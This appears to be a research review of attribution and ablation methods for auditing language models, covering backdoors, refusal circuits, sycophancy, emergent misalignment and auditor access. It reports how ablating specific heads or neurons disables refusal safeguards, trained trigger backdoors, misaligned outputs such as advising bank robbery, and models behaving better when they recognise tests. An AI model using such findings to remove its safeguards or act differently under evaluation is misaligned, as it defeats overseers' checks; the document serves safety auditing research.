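Shah and colleagues took a more realistic approach with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's output. They chose what the model would learn and let ordinary training determine where it was stored. They added a small blue square to half the aeroplane pictures in a ResNet-18's training data. The model learned to associate the square with aeroplanes, and adding the square to test pictures cut its accuracy from 89% to 37%.

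To find the filters responsible, the researchers calculated COAR scores for ten pictures, each with and without the square. For each filter, they divided the difference between its average scores on the two sets by the standard error of that difference. A strongly negative result meant that removing the filter would help much more on pictures with the square than on those without it. Removing the 25 most negative filters, about 1% of the total, raised accuracy on pictures with the square to 84% and changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most one percentage point.

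This is a good result for forward-only perturbation, which found, without gradients, a small group of components whose removal repaired the model. It doesn't establish that those 25 filters were the only place where the backdoor could be disabled, since nobody knew the true location. The test also depended on knowing the trigger. An auditor who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know its trigger, and can't make matched pairs like these until they find it.

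## Comparisons on refusal and on giving in to the user

Tests that use planted sentences or backdoors have a known answer, but auditors more often have to explain behaviours that came from ordinary training. Researchers have closely studied two of these behaviours, refusing harmful requests and sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong). Nobody knows which components truly cause either one, so most of these studies judge a ranking by ablating its top components. One of them directly compares gradient methods with a method that needs no backward pass.

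### A score from two forward passes

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, set out to rank every feed-forward neuron in a model without computing gradients. They work at Palo Alto Networks, a security company. Their behaviour metric for refusal is

refusal gap = average logit of refusal openings − average logit of compliant openings,

measured at the first token of the answer. Refusal openings include "I" and "Sorry", and compliant ones include "Sure" and "Here".

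They run the model on a harmful request and on a copy with misspelt key words, which disrupts the model's recognition of the request. Each neuron's score is then

score = c × (a′ − a),

where a and a′ are the neuron's activations on the two prompts. The link term c is the amount by which one unit of activation would raise the refusal gap if the neuron's output went straight to the final logits. It depends only on the weights. If a neuron's activation falls from 3 to 1 and its c is 0.2, its score is −0.4.

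This is the attribution-patching formula with c in place of the gradient. c covers only the direct route from the neuron to the output, while the gradient also covers routes through later layers. c is still a derivative, but it is simple enough to read off the weights. The method also perturbs the input instead of the neurons, so the ranking involves no interventions on components. It is therefore neither black-box in the auditing sense nor purely forward-only perturbation.

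The shortcut fails in Gemma models, which normalise each block's output as well as its input. For these models, Liu and colleagues estimate the full gradient from forward passes by slightly raising and lowering each neuron's activation and measuring the change in the refusal gap. This takes two passes per neuron, twice as many as exact patching.

### The comparison with gradients

Liu and colleagues compared their ranking with three gradient methods on six models. They set the outputs of the 10 or 50 highest-ranked neurons to zero and measured the change in the refusal gap. The table shows the percentage fall, first for 10 neurons and then for 50. A negative number means the gap grew.

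| Model | Gradient alone | Gradient × activation | Integrated gradients | Perturbation probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | −31.6 / 31.6 | −13.4 / 29.6 | 2.1 / 29.8 | −4.5 / 29.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.0 / 51.7 | 37.4 / 45.1 | 40.7 / 37.5 | 56.2 / 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.5 / 37.4 | 27.6 / 46.7 | 31.5 / 63.0 | 26.4 / 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.6 / 40.8 | 37.8 / 54.6 | 48.5 / 64.1 | 50.7 / 58.0 |
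| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.7 / 20.8 | −15.1 / 40.3 | −4.5 / 49.4 | −3.6 / 33.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.1 / 38.2 | 25.2 / 41.5 | 22.2 / 43.4 | 10.7 / 30.2 |

With 50 neurons, integrated gradients did best on four of the six models and perturbation probing on one, with a tie on Qwen3.5-2B. On average, integrated gradients lowered the gap by 48% and perturbation probing by 45%. With 10 neurons, perturbation probing did best on two models, each gradient method did best on one, and nothing worked on Qwen3.5-2B. Integrated gradients and perturbation probing both lowered the gap by about 23% on average. According to the paper's summary, perturbation probing won on Qwen models and gradients won on Llama, but with 50 neurons perturbation probing won on only one of the four Qwen models.

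That one clear win, on Qwen3-4B, is also less reliable than it looks. When Liu and colleagues tested the model on 200 other harmful prompts, removing the top 10 neurons lowered the gap by only 1.8%, compared with 56.2% in the table. Removing the top 50 lowered it by 56.6%, close to the table's figure. The results for 10 neurons therefore deserve little weight in an audit.

Liu and colleagues say the differences arise because gradients find neurons that matter for any task, while their own score finds neurons specific to refusal.

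That explanation fails because the test uses gradients of the refusal gap itself. A simpler difference is that gradient × activation multiplies by the neuron's whole activation, which amounts to comparing it with zero, while perturbation probing multiplies by the activation's change between two matched prompts. The test therefore varies both the derivative and the replacement value. Attribution patching on the same pairs of prompts would have separated their effects, but Liu and colleagues did not include it.

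The direct link probably works best when few layers remain between a neuron and the output. In Qwen3-4B, the top 50 neurons were all in the last fifth of the network, and the sum of their direct contributions predicted the effect of removing them on a linear version of the metric to within 3.7%. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing 50 neurons had 11% more effect than predicted, and removing 1,000 had 37% more. An early-layer neuron that acts only through later attention heads can score near zero even if it has a large effect on the output.

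A high score doesn't guarantee an effect either. When Liu and colleagues applied the method to eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B, ablating the top 50 neurons had no effect on six of them, including factual recall and the choice between English and Chinese.

### Changing the wording of a refusal

Ablating the top 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B changed the form of about 80% of its answers to 520 harmful prompts. Yet Liu and colleagues classed only three answers as compliance, and all three contained disclaimers. In 57% of the answers, a warning that the act was illegal and unethical replaced a stock refusal such as "I'm unable to assist with that request". Another 18% were unclear, some of them beginning like an article or a story.

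The neurons therefore seem to control the stock phrase more than the decision to refuse. The refusal gap could not show this, because it measures only the first token. Liu and colleagues had checked that the gap's sign correctly predicted whether the model would refuse for 94–100% of harmful prompts, but an ablation can break that relationship if it changes how refusals begin. Elsewhere, they report that the same ablation flipped 12 of 14 refusals to compliance. That is hard to reconcile with three in 520, unless they counted any answer without the usual opening as compliance in the smaller test.

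An auditor who looked only at the gap would conclude that the safeguard had mostly gone. With either a gradient or a perturbation ranking, the auditor has to read the full answers to find out whether that is true.

### Heads, neurons and learned masks

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, ablated attention heads one at a time by flattening each head's attention so that it favoured no token. Their Ships score measures how much ablating a head weakens the model's safety behaviour, and their Sahara search algorithm uses such scores to assemble groups of heads. According to Liu and colleagues, ablating a single head in a Llama 2 model raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4% to 64%. This is good evidence that forward-only perturbation can find a component that a safeguard depends on.

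*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes Ships as the average fall in the probability of refusal, with any rise counted as zero. Under this definition, a head that works against refusal scores zero, although it may be exactly what an auditor wants to find when a model has complied.

Yu and colleagues use gradients to train an on-off mask. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, disabling the 8.9% of heads that the mask selected raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.8% to 60%. Disabling 0.32% of neurons raised it to 96%. (Their "neurons" include single outputs inside the attention layers.) In this model, selecting neurons isolated refusal much better than selecting heads. Yu and colleagues don't run Ships or Sahara on the same prompts in their main experiments, so the results don't show whether the gradients or the choice of unit made the difference.

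They also trained a mask to find a small circuit that was sufficient for refusal. It kept 0.32% of heads and 1.38% of neurons, and the rate of harmful answers was zero. But a low rate is evidence of a working safeguard only if the model can still do other things, and a model that has lost nearly all its parts may be unable to write any answer, harmful or not. In another of their tests, a badly trained mask reduced both a backdoor's success rate and the model's score on school maths problems to zero.

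Arora and colleagues applied Matryoshka Attribution to the weight changes made by instruction training and found that a small share of these changes accounted for most refusals and was largely separate from the model's general abilities. But the weights that training changes may not be in the components that produce the behaviour. When Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after instruction training, every change above their threshold was in the attention layers, and none was in the 50 neurons they had identified. They suggest that training redirected signals through existing neurons.

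Results also vary between models. Ablating neurons chosen by perturbation probing lowered the refusal gap by 61% in Qwen3-4B, 39% in Gemma-3-4B and not at all in Gemma-2-9B. An auditor can't assume that a location found in one model will carry over to another, even in the same family.

### Matched random controls

Ablating any large set of components may disturb a model, so researchers often compare the selected set with a random one. In Qwen3-4B, ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed the refusal gap by 0.2%, compared with 64% for the selected neurons on the same prompts. This rules out general damage from removing 50 neurons as the cause of the larger effect. But many neurons contribute little on any given prompt, so even neurons chosen by a crude ranking of activity might have had a larger effect than random ones.

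Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, used a stricter comparison with random neurons. They studied harmful requests made in conversation and the same requests made when the model could act through tools, such as one for sending email. For each setting, they selected the neurons that contributed more to the model's internal signal of harm there than in the other setting. This signal is the position of the running sum along a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They drew the random neurons from the same layers as the selected ones and matched them for the overall size of their contribution.

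Across seven models with a standard design, the selected neurons reduced the harm signal more than the random ones in all 56 comparisons. The results for attention heads were less consistent, with random heads reducing the signal more than the selected heads in six of 28 comparisons. All six involved sets of only four heads, and the difference was small in four of the six comparisons. With 16 heads, the random set never did significantly better.

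This doesn't show that attribution to heads is useless. Rodríguez and colleagues chose heads whose contributions differed between the two settings, so heads with an equally large contribution in both could reasonably have a larger effect. They drew only one random set for each comparison, and they caution that other heads may compensate for the ablated ones (self-repair). They also measured the harm signal, not whether the model refused. Still, an auditor who ablated four selected heads and saw a large effect could easily have credited the selection, when ablating four other heads of similar strength would have had as large an effect. Drawing several matched sets would show how often that happens.

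### Giving in to the user

Sycophancy is easier to turn into a metric than refusal, because the auditor can use questions with known answers. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly until the user stated a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". They patched activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and measured how much this restored the right answer.

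That comparison alone would not separate components that carry the user's opinion from those that select any answer. Chen and colleagues therefore added a third prompt with no opinion, in which they swapped the labels of two choices so that the correct letter changed. A head that selects answers should matter in both comparisons, while a head that carries the opinion should matter only when the prompt includes an opinion.

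In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two kinds of head were in different parts of the network. Patching the running sum at the last token began to undo the opinion's influence around layer 12 but affected the swapped labels only from layer 17. Heads' effects in the two comparisons had a correlation of 0.85 in the later layers but only 0.26 in the earlier ones, where some heads mattered only when the user had stated an opinion. Ablating a small set of these early heads removed most of the sycophancy and left accuracy on the plain questions almost unchanged. In the other two models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion signal was spread over more heads.

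Eight of the ten heads with the largest effects were the same on questions with free-form answers, so the early heads were not just tracking answer letters. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", without proposing an answer, a different set of heads suppressed the model's original answer. An auditor who tested only prompts in which the user stated an opinion would have missed this second mechanism, whether or not they used gradients.

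Another approach is to train a simple classifier, or probe, to detect sycophancy from each head's output. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) used probes to select heads and found that the highest-scoring ones attended mainly to the later part of the dialogue. But a probe shows only that a head's output contains the information. In the study by Chen and colleagues, probes could detect the user's wrong answer in both the early heads and the later answer-selecting heads, so patching was needed to tell them apart. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) similarly reports that the head most specific to sycophancy was found only through ablation, after an analysis of attention patterns had missed it. It also found a group of heads that could substitute for one another, so ablating them one at a time would underestimate their importance.

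Liu and colleagues looked for sycophancy neurons instead. Their smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, answered 30 factual questions correctly, then gave in on 11 of them when the user disagreed. After they ablated 20 neurons, it gave in on none. But ablating just 10 of these neurons also stopped the model from correcting false statements in a user's first message, which it had previously done 51.5% of the time. Doubling the output of the 10 neurons raised that rate to 88%. The neurons seem to make the model question whatever statement came before, whether it was a user's false claim or the model's own correct answer.

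Some of this may again reflect a change only in the model's opening words. When asked to confirm that the capital of France is London, the ablated model began with "Yes, that is correct" but then said the capital was Paris. The neurons also interacted. Ablating one neuron alone changed the outcome on one of 16 prompts, and ablating another alone changed it on two, but ablating both together changed it on five.

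### A safeguard is not the source of the harm

The heads that carry a user's opinion help cause the wrong answer, whereas refusal components prevent a harmful one. The knowledge needed to write the harmful answer may be elsewhere in the model, so finding the components whose removal makes the model comply does not show where the harmful content comes from.

Suppose that component R detects that a request is dangerous, S turns this into a refusal, and K supplies the dangerous facts. On a request that the model refuses, ablating R or S lowers the refusal gap. Ablating K may leave it unchanged, because the gap is measured at the first token, before the model has used the facts. In that case, a sweep with this metric would rank K at the bottom, and so would a gradient method.

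Suppose a jailbreak gets an answer by keeping R inactive. Ablating R or S in that run has no effect, because neither is doing anything. Restoring R's value from a run on the plain request brings the refusal back, which shows where the safeguard failed. To find K, the auditor needs a run where the model complied and a different metric, such as the probability of the dangerous facts.

Real models can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of harmful requests in conversation, but only 10% when Rodríguez and colleagues told it to carry them out with tools. The direction that separated harmful from harmless requests in conversation still did so fairly well for tool requests, with a score of 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model still represented much of the harm but usually complied, so an auditor who looked only for a missing harm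 signal would have missed the cause.

Yu and colleagues trained a backdoor into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so that it gave harmful answers whenever a short trigger appeared, then used their mask to find the neurons responsible. Disabling 0.13% of the neurons cut the trigger's success rate from 90.6% to 5.5% and lowered accuracy on maths problems by less than two percentage points. The larger drop in the paper's abstract, from 100% to 0.4%, is for a different backdoor, which made the model refuse. The same method can thus find a safeguard or a source of harm, depending on the behaviour it is trained on. A developer would want to disable the backdoor's neurons but protect those that produce refusals.

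## Case studies of models that produce harmful or false outputs

To find where harmful content comes from, researchers often study models with emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model malicious on unrelated subjects too. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) describe how GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, behaved after it was trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

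### Scoring two million latents by gradient

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, OpenAI researchers Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used gradients to look for the source of unwanted behaviour in two models. One model had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. The other sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. Each model answered some prompts well on one attempt and badly on another, so the researchers could pair good and bad answers to the same prompt. They collected 35 pairs from the first model and 148 from the second.

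The components were the latents of a sparse autoencoder, about two million directions in the running sum at a middle layer. For a single answer, latent i gets the score

score(i) = average over t of −(g_t · d_i) × ((a_t − ā) · d_i).

Here t runs over the tokens of the prompt, a_t is the running sum at token t, ā is its average over many other prompts, and d_i is the latent's direction. The loss is minus the log probability of the answer, and g_t is its gradient. The score is the attribution-patching estimate of how much the loss would change if the component of a_t along d_i were replaced with its average value at every token. A positive score means the latent made the answer more likely. The researchers subtracted the good answer's score from the bad answer's and averaged the difference over all the pairs.

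Both answers follow the same prompt, so a_t is the same for both and only the gradient differs. The subtraction therefore amounts to using the behaviour metric

m = log P(bad answer) − log P(good answer),

which does for whole answers what the logit difference does for "Mary" and "John". A latent that becomes active only once the model has started writing gets no credit, because the score covers only the prompt.

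The formula also ignores the autoencoder's calculation of how active each latent is. The two million directions must overlap because the space has far fewer dimensions, so an inactive latent can score highly when active latents point partly in the same direction.

Ablating two million latents on 35 pairs was infeasible because it would have taken about 140 million forward passes, even if each pass replaced a latent at every token of the prompt at once. The gradient scores take about as much computation as 210 forward passes.

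Dupre la Tour and Mossing kept the 100 latents with the highest scores for each behaviour and tested them by steering, which means adding or subtracting a multiple of a latent's direction while the model writes. They subtracted each latent in the misbehaving model to see if bad answers became rarer, and added it in a separate well-behaved model to see if they became more common. GPT-5 graded the answers. Many of the latents changed the behaviour more than random latents typically did. Several also had directions close to those of words such as "murdering", "fraudulent" and "immoral", which suggests what they represent.

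The same latent ranked first for both behaviours and induced each most strongly. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and unwanted validation by 40%. These are probably percentage points, since the separate model showed no misalignment before steering. Text that strongly activates the latent tends to be heated political argument, and steering with it makes the model write inflammatory prose, so the researchers call it the "provocative" feature. The two behaviours may share a cause, or enough provocation may lead a grader to rate almost any answer as worse.

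Dupre la Tour and Mossing did not compare the gradient scores with an ablation sweep. They ruled out ablating every latent because it would take too much computation, but ablating the top 100 on the 35 pairs would have taken only about 7,000 forward passes. Also ablating a few hundred latents chosen at random would have given some idea of how often the gradient underestimates an effect. The study shows that a gradient ranking can find latents that steer a model, but not how accurate the scores are or which important latents they missed.

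### Choosing latents by their activity

The study did compare its ranking with an older one that uses no gradients. Wang and colleagues had developed the older method earlier in 2025. They took an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents and measured how active each latent was on 44 prompts, before and after training GPT-4o on bad advice. They then:

1. ranked the latents by how much their activity had increased, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000;
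2. steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 at a fixed strength;
3. adjusted the strength for the most promising latents, so that no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent;
4. kept the 10 latents that most strongly controlled misalignment.

The strongest latent responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the models trained on bad advice. Several of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm. The researchers suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the ones who would give it. Those characters also misbehave in other ways, so the misalignment spreads.

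The increase in the toxic persona latent's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still scored zero on the misalignment test.

The increase in a latent's activity was only a rough guide to its causal effect. The ten latents that steered the model most strongly ranked 10th, 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd by increase in activity. A shortlist of the top 100 would have included only four of them.

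Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared two shortlists of 100 latents, one with the highest gradient scores and one with the largest differences in activity. For both behaviours, the gradient shortlist included more latents that could steer the model, and its latents had a larger average effect. But the rankings differed in more than the use of gradients. The activity ranking compared a misaligned model with an aligned one, while the gradient ranking compared two answers from the same model. The gradient method is therefore more practical when an auditor has no aligned version of the model for comparison.

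*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives stronger evidence that gradients choose latents better than activity does. Guo, Li and Chen studied ordinary tasks in four models and checked the predictions by intervening. In one example, chosen to illustrate the problem, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent with the strongest statistical link to the answer barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. A single backward pass closely predicted both results.

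Across the four models, the gradient correctly predicted whether ablating a latent would raise or lower the answer's probability in 91–97% of cases where ablation had an effect. Predictions based on how the latent's activity varied with the answer were right in 17–35% of those cases. This is worse than guessing partly because many of the latents were never active at the one position this method used, and the resulting predictions of no change counted as wrong.

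Guo and colleagues also prove that activity alone can't generally determine the effect of an intervention. If two latents always fire together and the output depends only on the second, both have the same statistical link to the output, but steering with the first doesn't change the output. A gradient distinguishes the two latents, as ablating each one would.

### What steering proves

If adding a latent's direction makes a well-behaved model misbehave, the direction is sufficient to cause the behaviour in that model at that strength. If subtracting it stops a model from misbehaving, the misbehaviour depends on something the subtraction changes. Neither result shows that the latent produced the original harmful answer.

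A latent could pass both steering tests without having contributed to a harmful answer. Suppose latent A caused the answer while latent B was inactive. Adding B to a well-behaved model might also produce harmful answers. Subtracting B from the misbehaving model pushes the running sum below its usual value along B's direction, which could counteract A in later layers. Ablating B would correctly show no effect, because its value was already zero. Both studies reduced this risk somewhat by steering only with latents that had become more active or that gradient-based scores linked to the bad answers.

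Turning a latent up can also give different results from turning it down. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* covers the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. The latent that fell furthest is normally active where an assistant's reply begins. Turning it up reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model, with less than 1% of the answers incoherent. But many of the latents that best restored good behaviour caused little misalignment when the researchers turned them down in the original model, so losing any one of them does not seem to be enough to produce the harm.

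A latent that strongly steers a behaviour may not be necessary for it. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that penalises chosen latents during training so that the model can't become misaligned through them. In one run on bad financial advice, about 32% of the answers were misaligned after two passes through the data, despite a heavy penalty. Training may have produced the same behaviour through a different mechanism. If so, an auditor who switched off the known latents could conclude too early that the model was safe.

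Steering is also a poor check on the gradient estimates, because it often involves much larger changes than the gradient can describe. Guo and colleagues found that gradients predicted the effect of small steering steps almost perfectly and remained useful for steps as large as a latent's highest observed activity. At five times that size, most predictions were off by more than half. A latent with an accurate gradient score could therefore fail a strong steering test, and one with a poor score could pass.

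Wang and colleagues point out that their audit was fairly easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, a grader could recognise it, it appeared often, and they had the model from before a short period of training. Repair was also easy. In a model that had become misaligned by learning to write insecure code, 35 more training steps on secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%, and this didn't require knowing which latents were involved.

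### Misalignment in heads and weights

Researchers can search for the source of misalignment without gradients when there are only a few hundred components to test. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. To get a metric that covered whole answers, they averaged the residual stream over the tokens of misaligned answers and of aligned answers, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction for misalignment.

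They then ran the original model on 50 prompts, replaced one head's output with the same head's output from the retrained model, and measured how far this turned the running sum at layer 23 towards the misaligned direction. Testing all 368 heads in the earlier layers takes about 18,400 patched runs for each retrained model. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three retrained models.

For the main test, the researchers instead replaced the outputs of each retrained model's top five heads with those of the original model while the retrained model wrote its answers. They compared this with replacing ten random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the top five. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

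| Training data | No heads replaced | Top five replaced | Random five replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The selected heads did better than each of the ten random sets in all three models, and the answers were no less coherent. This is good evidence that forward-only perturbation can find components that matter for a harmful output, as opposed to a refusal. The experiment also tests the model's own behaviour more directly than strong steering does, because the replacement values come from a real model running on the same text. However, it used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. The search also left out feed-forward blocks, which the training had changed too and which may account for some of the remaining misalignment.

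Arora and colleagues used gradients to study the same phenomenon in weights. They trained models on narrow datasets, including bad medical and financial advice, then used Matryoshka Attribution to score how much the change to each row of every weight matrix mattered. They added the highest-scoring changes to the original model and measured its behaviour on the subject of the training and on other subjects.

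About 0.1% of the changes recovered nearly all the improvement on new examples of the training task. The narrow behaviour usually returned with less than 1% of the changes, while the broader effects generally needed more. On some datasets, a tiny share of the changes preserved what the model had learned and almost eliminated the unwanted spread to other subjects. In Qwen2.5-14B trained on medical advice, however, the narrow and broad misalignment appeared together as the researchers added changes, so the ranking did not separate them.

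The design partly explains the mixed results. Arora and colleagues trained the mask to reproduce the training answers and measured broad misalignment only afterwards, so the training didn't select for changes that caused the broad effect. They could have trained it on a judge's ratings of unrelated answers, as they did for refusal. They compared their method with a random ranking, the gradient times the weight change, and a variant of integrated gradients that uses randomly chosen points. None of these measures the exact effect of individual weight changes, so the experiment doesn't show how well a perturbation ranking would have done.

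### Hallucination neurons

False statements are harder to study in this way than emergent misalignment, because there is usually no version of the model without the problem. Some researchers claim that a handful of "hallucination neurons" can predict and influence whether a model answers falsely. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested this claim on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B.

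They asked each question ten times and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly every time or never. They then trained a classifier to distinguish these two groups using the activity of 348,160 neurons, with a penalty that forced most of the neurons' weights to zero. For Gemma, nine neurons kept nonzero weights on general trivia questions. The classifier scored 0.811, where 0.5 is chance, so the neurons carry information about whether the answer will be right. But like the sycophancy probes, this method can't show that the neurons play a causal role, because it uses neither gradients nor interventions on the model.

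The researchers switched the nine neurons off on 500 questions, and accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, a fall more than half as large. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random ones, but their significance test compares the selected neurons with the unaltered model, so it doesn't test the one-point difference between selected and random neurons.

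A bigger problem is that switching the neurons off made the model less accurate. If they caused hallucination, accuracy should have risen. The classifier can select neurons that signal correct answers as well as ones that signal errors, so the fall isn't contradictory, but it doesn't identify a source of false answers. In MedGemma, accuracy on biomedical questions fell both when the researchers switched the selected neurons off and when they doubled their output, which could mean that any disturbance to these neurons harms the model. Cavus and colleagues did not test other abilities and acknowledge that they can't rule out general damage.

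The list of neurons was also far from unique. In Gemma, 19 of the 22 neurons selected across three sets of questions had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron outside the list. When two neurons nearly always fire together, either is enough for the classifier, so which one it selects is close to arbitrary. Retraining on resampled data gave lists whose average overlap was 0.45 to 0.69, and using a penalty that spreads weight over similar neurons reproduced the original choice at most a quarter of the time. No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions. An auditor who removed the "hallucination neurons" on one list might leave their near-duplicates in place.

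### The comparison nobody has published

No 2026 study appears to report results from both gradient attribution and an exact perturbation sweep on the same harmful or false output. The studies of emergent misalignment use different models, components and metrics, so we can't tell from their success rates which family of methods is better. Liu and colleagues compared gradients with a forward-pass score, but they studied refusal, which is a safeguard rather than a harmful or false output.

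The closest case is false agreement with a user. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked attention heads in twelve models by how much their outputs differed when a user's belief was wrong instead of right. Many of the same heads also responded to false statements that no user had endorsed. Switching off 13 of them in Gemma-2-2B raised the rate of false agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging plain statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. These heads seem to reduce false agreement rather than cause it.

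Pandey writes that activation patching and attribution patching both reproduced the ranking in models with up to 8 billion weights. The supporting figures cover only activation patching, whose scores correlated moderately with the original ranking (0.41 to 0.61). Without the scores from attribution patching, the gradient method, readers cannot tell which components the two methods scored differently.

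The type of perturbation also mattered in the larger models. Replacing the outputs of 57 heads in Llama-3.1-70B with their averages had no clear effect on false agreement, but removing a single direction from the running sum raised false agreement by 10.5 percentage points. Pandey attributes the difference to redundancy among the heads. A comparison on a model of this size would therefore need to include joint perturbations.

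*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) applies both attribution patching and activation patching to refusal rather than to harmful outputs, and warns that the two methods can give a component scores with opposite signs. Curvature or paths whose effects nearly cancel are more likely causes than the paper's explanation that gradients miss a component's indirect effects, since a backward pass includes those effects. For a harmful output, a wrong sign from attribution patching would lead an auditor to suppress a component that was restraining the model. Activation patching on that component would reveal the error.

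## What an auditor can run

### What each level of access allows

The methods an auditor can run depend on the access the developer allows. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that access to outputs alone is too little for a rigorous audit. An auditor with only outputs can prove that a failure exists by producing an example, but can't prove that no failure exists, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. For example, to show that a model doesn't pander to its users' politics, the auditor can only collect conversations in which it didn't. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor with access to activations can also train a classifier on them to detect whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence against pandering than any set of conversations, though a better classifier might have succeeded.

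*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats access to outputs as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. It argues, among other things, that outputs show how a system behaves in practice. An auditor doing attribution also needs ordinary outputs to establish which behaviour to explain, because users never interact with the ablated model.

| Access | What the auditor can run |
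|---|---|
| Outputs only | Changes to the prompt; sampling and grading of answers |
| Log probabilities | A precise behaviour metric for the whole model, but no scores for components |
| Reading activations | Probes and rankings by activity, without any test of cause |
| Forward passes with intervention | Ablation, patching, steering, ACDC, COAR and sampled Shapley values |
| Gradients as well | Attribution patching, integrated gradients and learned masks |
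| Full weights | All of the above, plus weight ablation and retraining to test a repair |

Unlike existing access schemes, this table separates intervention from gradients. Casper and colleagues place mechanistic interpretability and gradient-based attacks at the same access level. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts observing activations as grey-box access, but changing them as white-box access, which also includes gradients. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists read and write access separately, but it too reserves full write access for the top level.

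Under these schemes, avoiding gradients doesn't make access easier for an auditor to get. Anyone who holds the weights can also run a backward pass, given enough memory. Forward-only perturbation would have an access advantage only if a developer offered an interface that let auditors overwrite activations but did not return derivatives.

### Why developers limit access

Developers worry most about leaks. Charnock and colleagues note that even log probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture, and that activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct its parameters. Supervising outside evaluators also takes staff time. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, add that a hostile state could exploit an evaluator's access. Casper and colleagues suggest a more self-interested motive for limiting access. A deeper audit might expose poor performance or careless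 risk management, which could damage the company's reputation or make it legally liable.

Auditors can run attribution methods without much information leaving the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors write their tests on a mock version of the model and submit them to run on the real one. An ablation sweep or a gradient ranking could run this way and return one score per component. The developer would still need to check the submitted code, since someone could reconstruct the parameters from some combinations of weights and activations. Auditors could also work at the developer's offices, much as nuclear inspectors visit plants.

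### What outside evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

Few outside evaluators of commercial models seem to have had the access that attribution requires. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators often had only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to model internals as "currently highly limited" and at the developer's discretion.

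Access to unreleased models improved in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the independent evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, including unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily give the UK institute recent models before release. But early access alone doesn't allow attribution, because written reasoning is model output, and an auditor can't calculate an attention head's effect from it.

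In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research asks developers for access to activations, fine-tuning and "steerable endpoints", which would let outsiders suppress a chosen internal signal while the model runs. It asks for this because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better in them. When researchers deleted signs of this recognition from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Anthropic suppressed the corresponding internal signals in two of its models and found some increase in misaligned behaviour. Without these tools, an auditor may never see the harmful answers that attribution is meant to explain.

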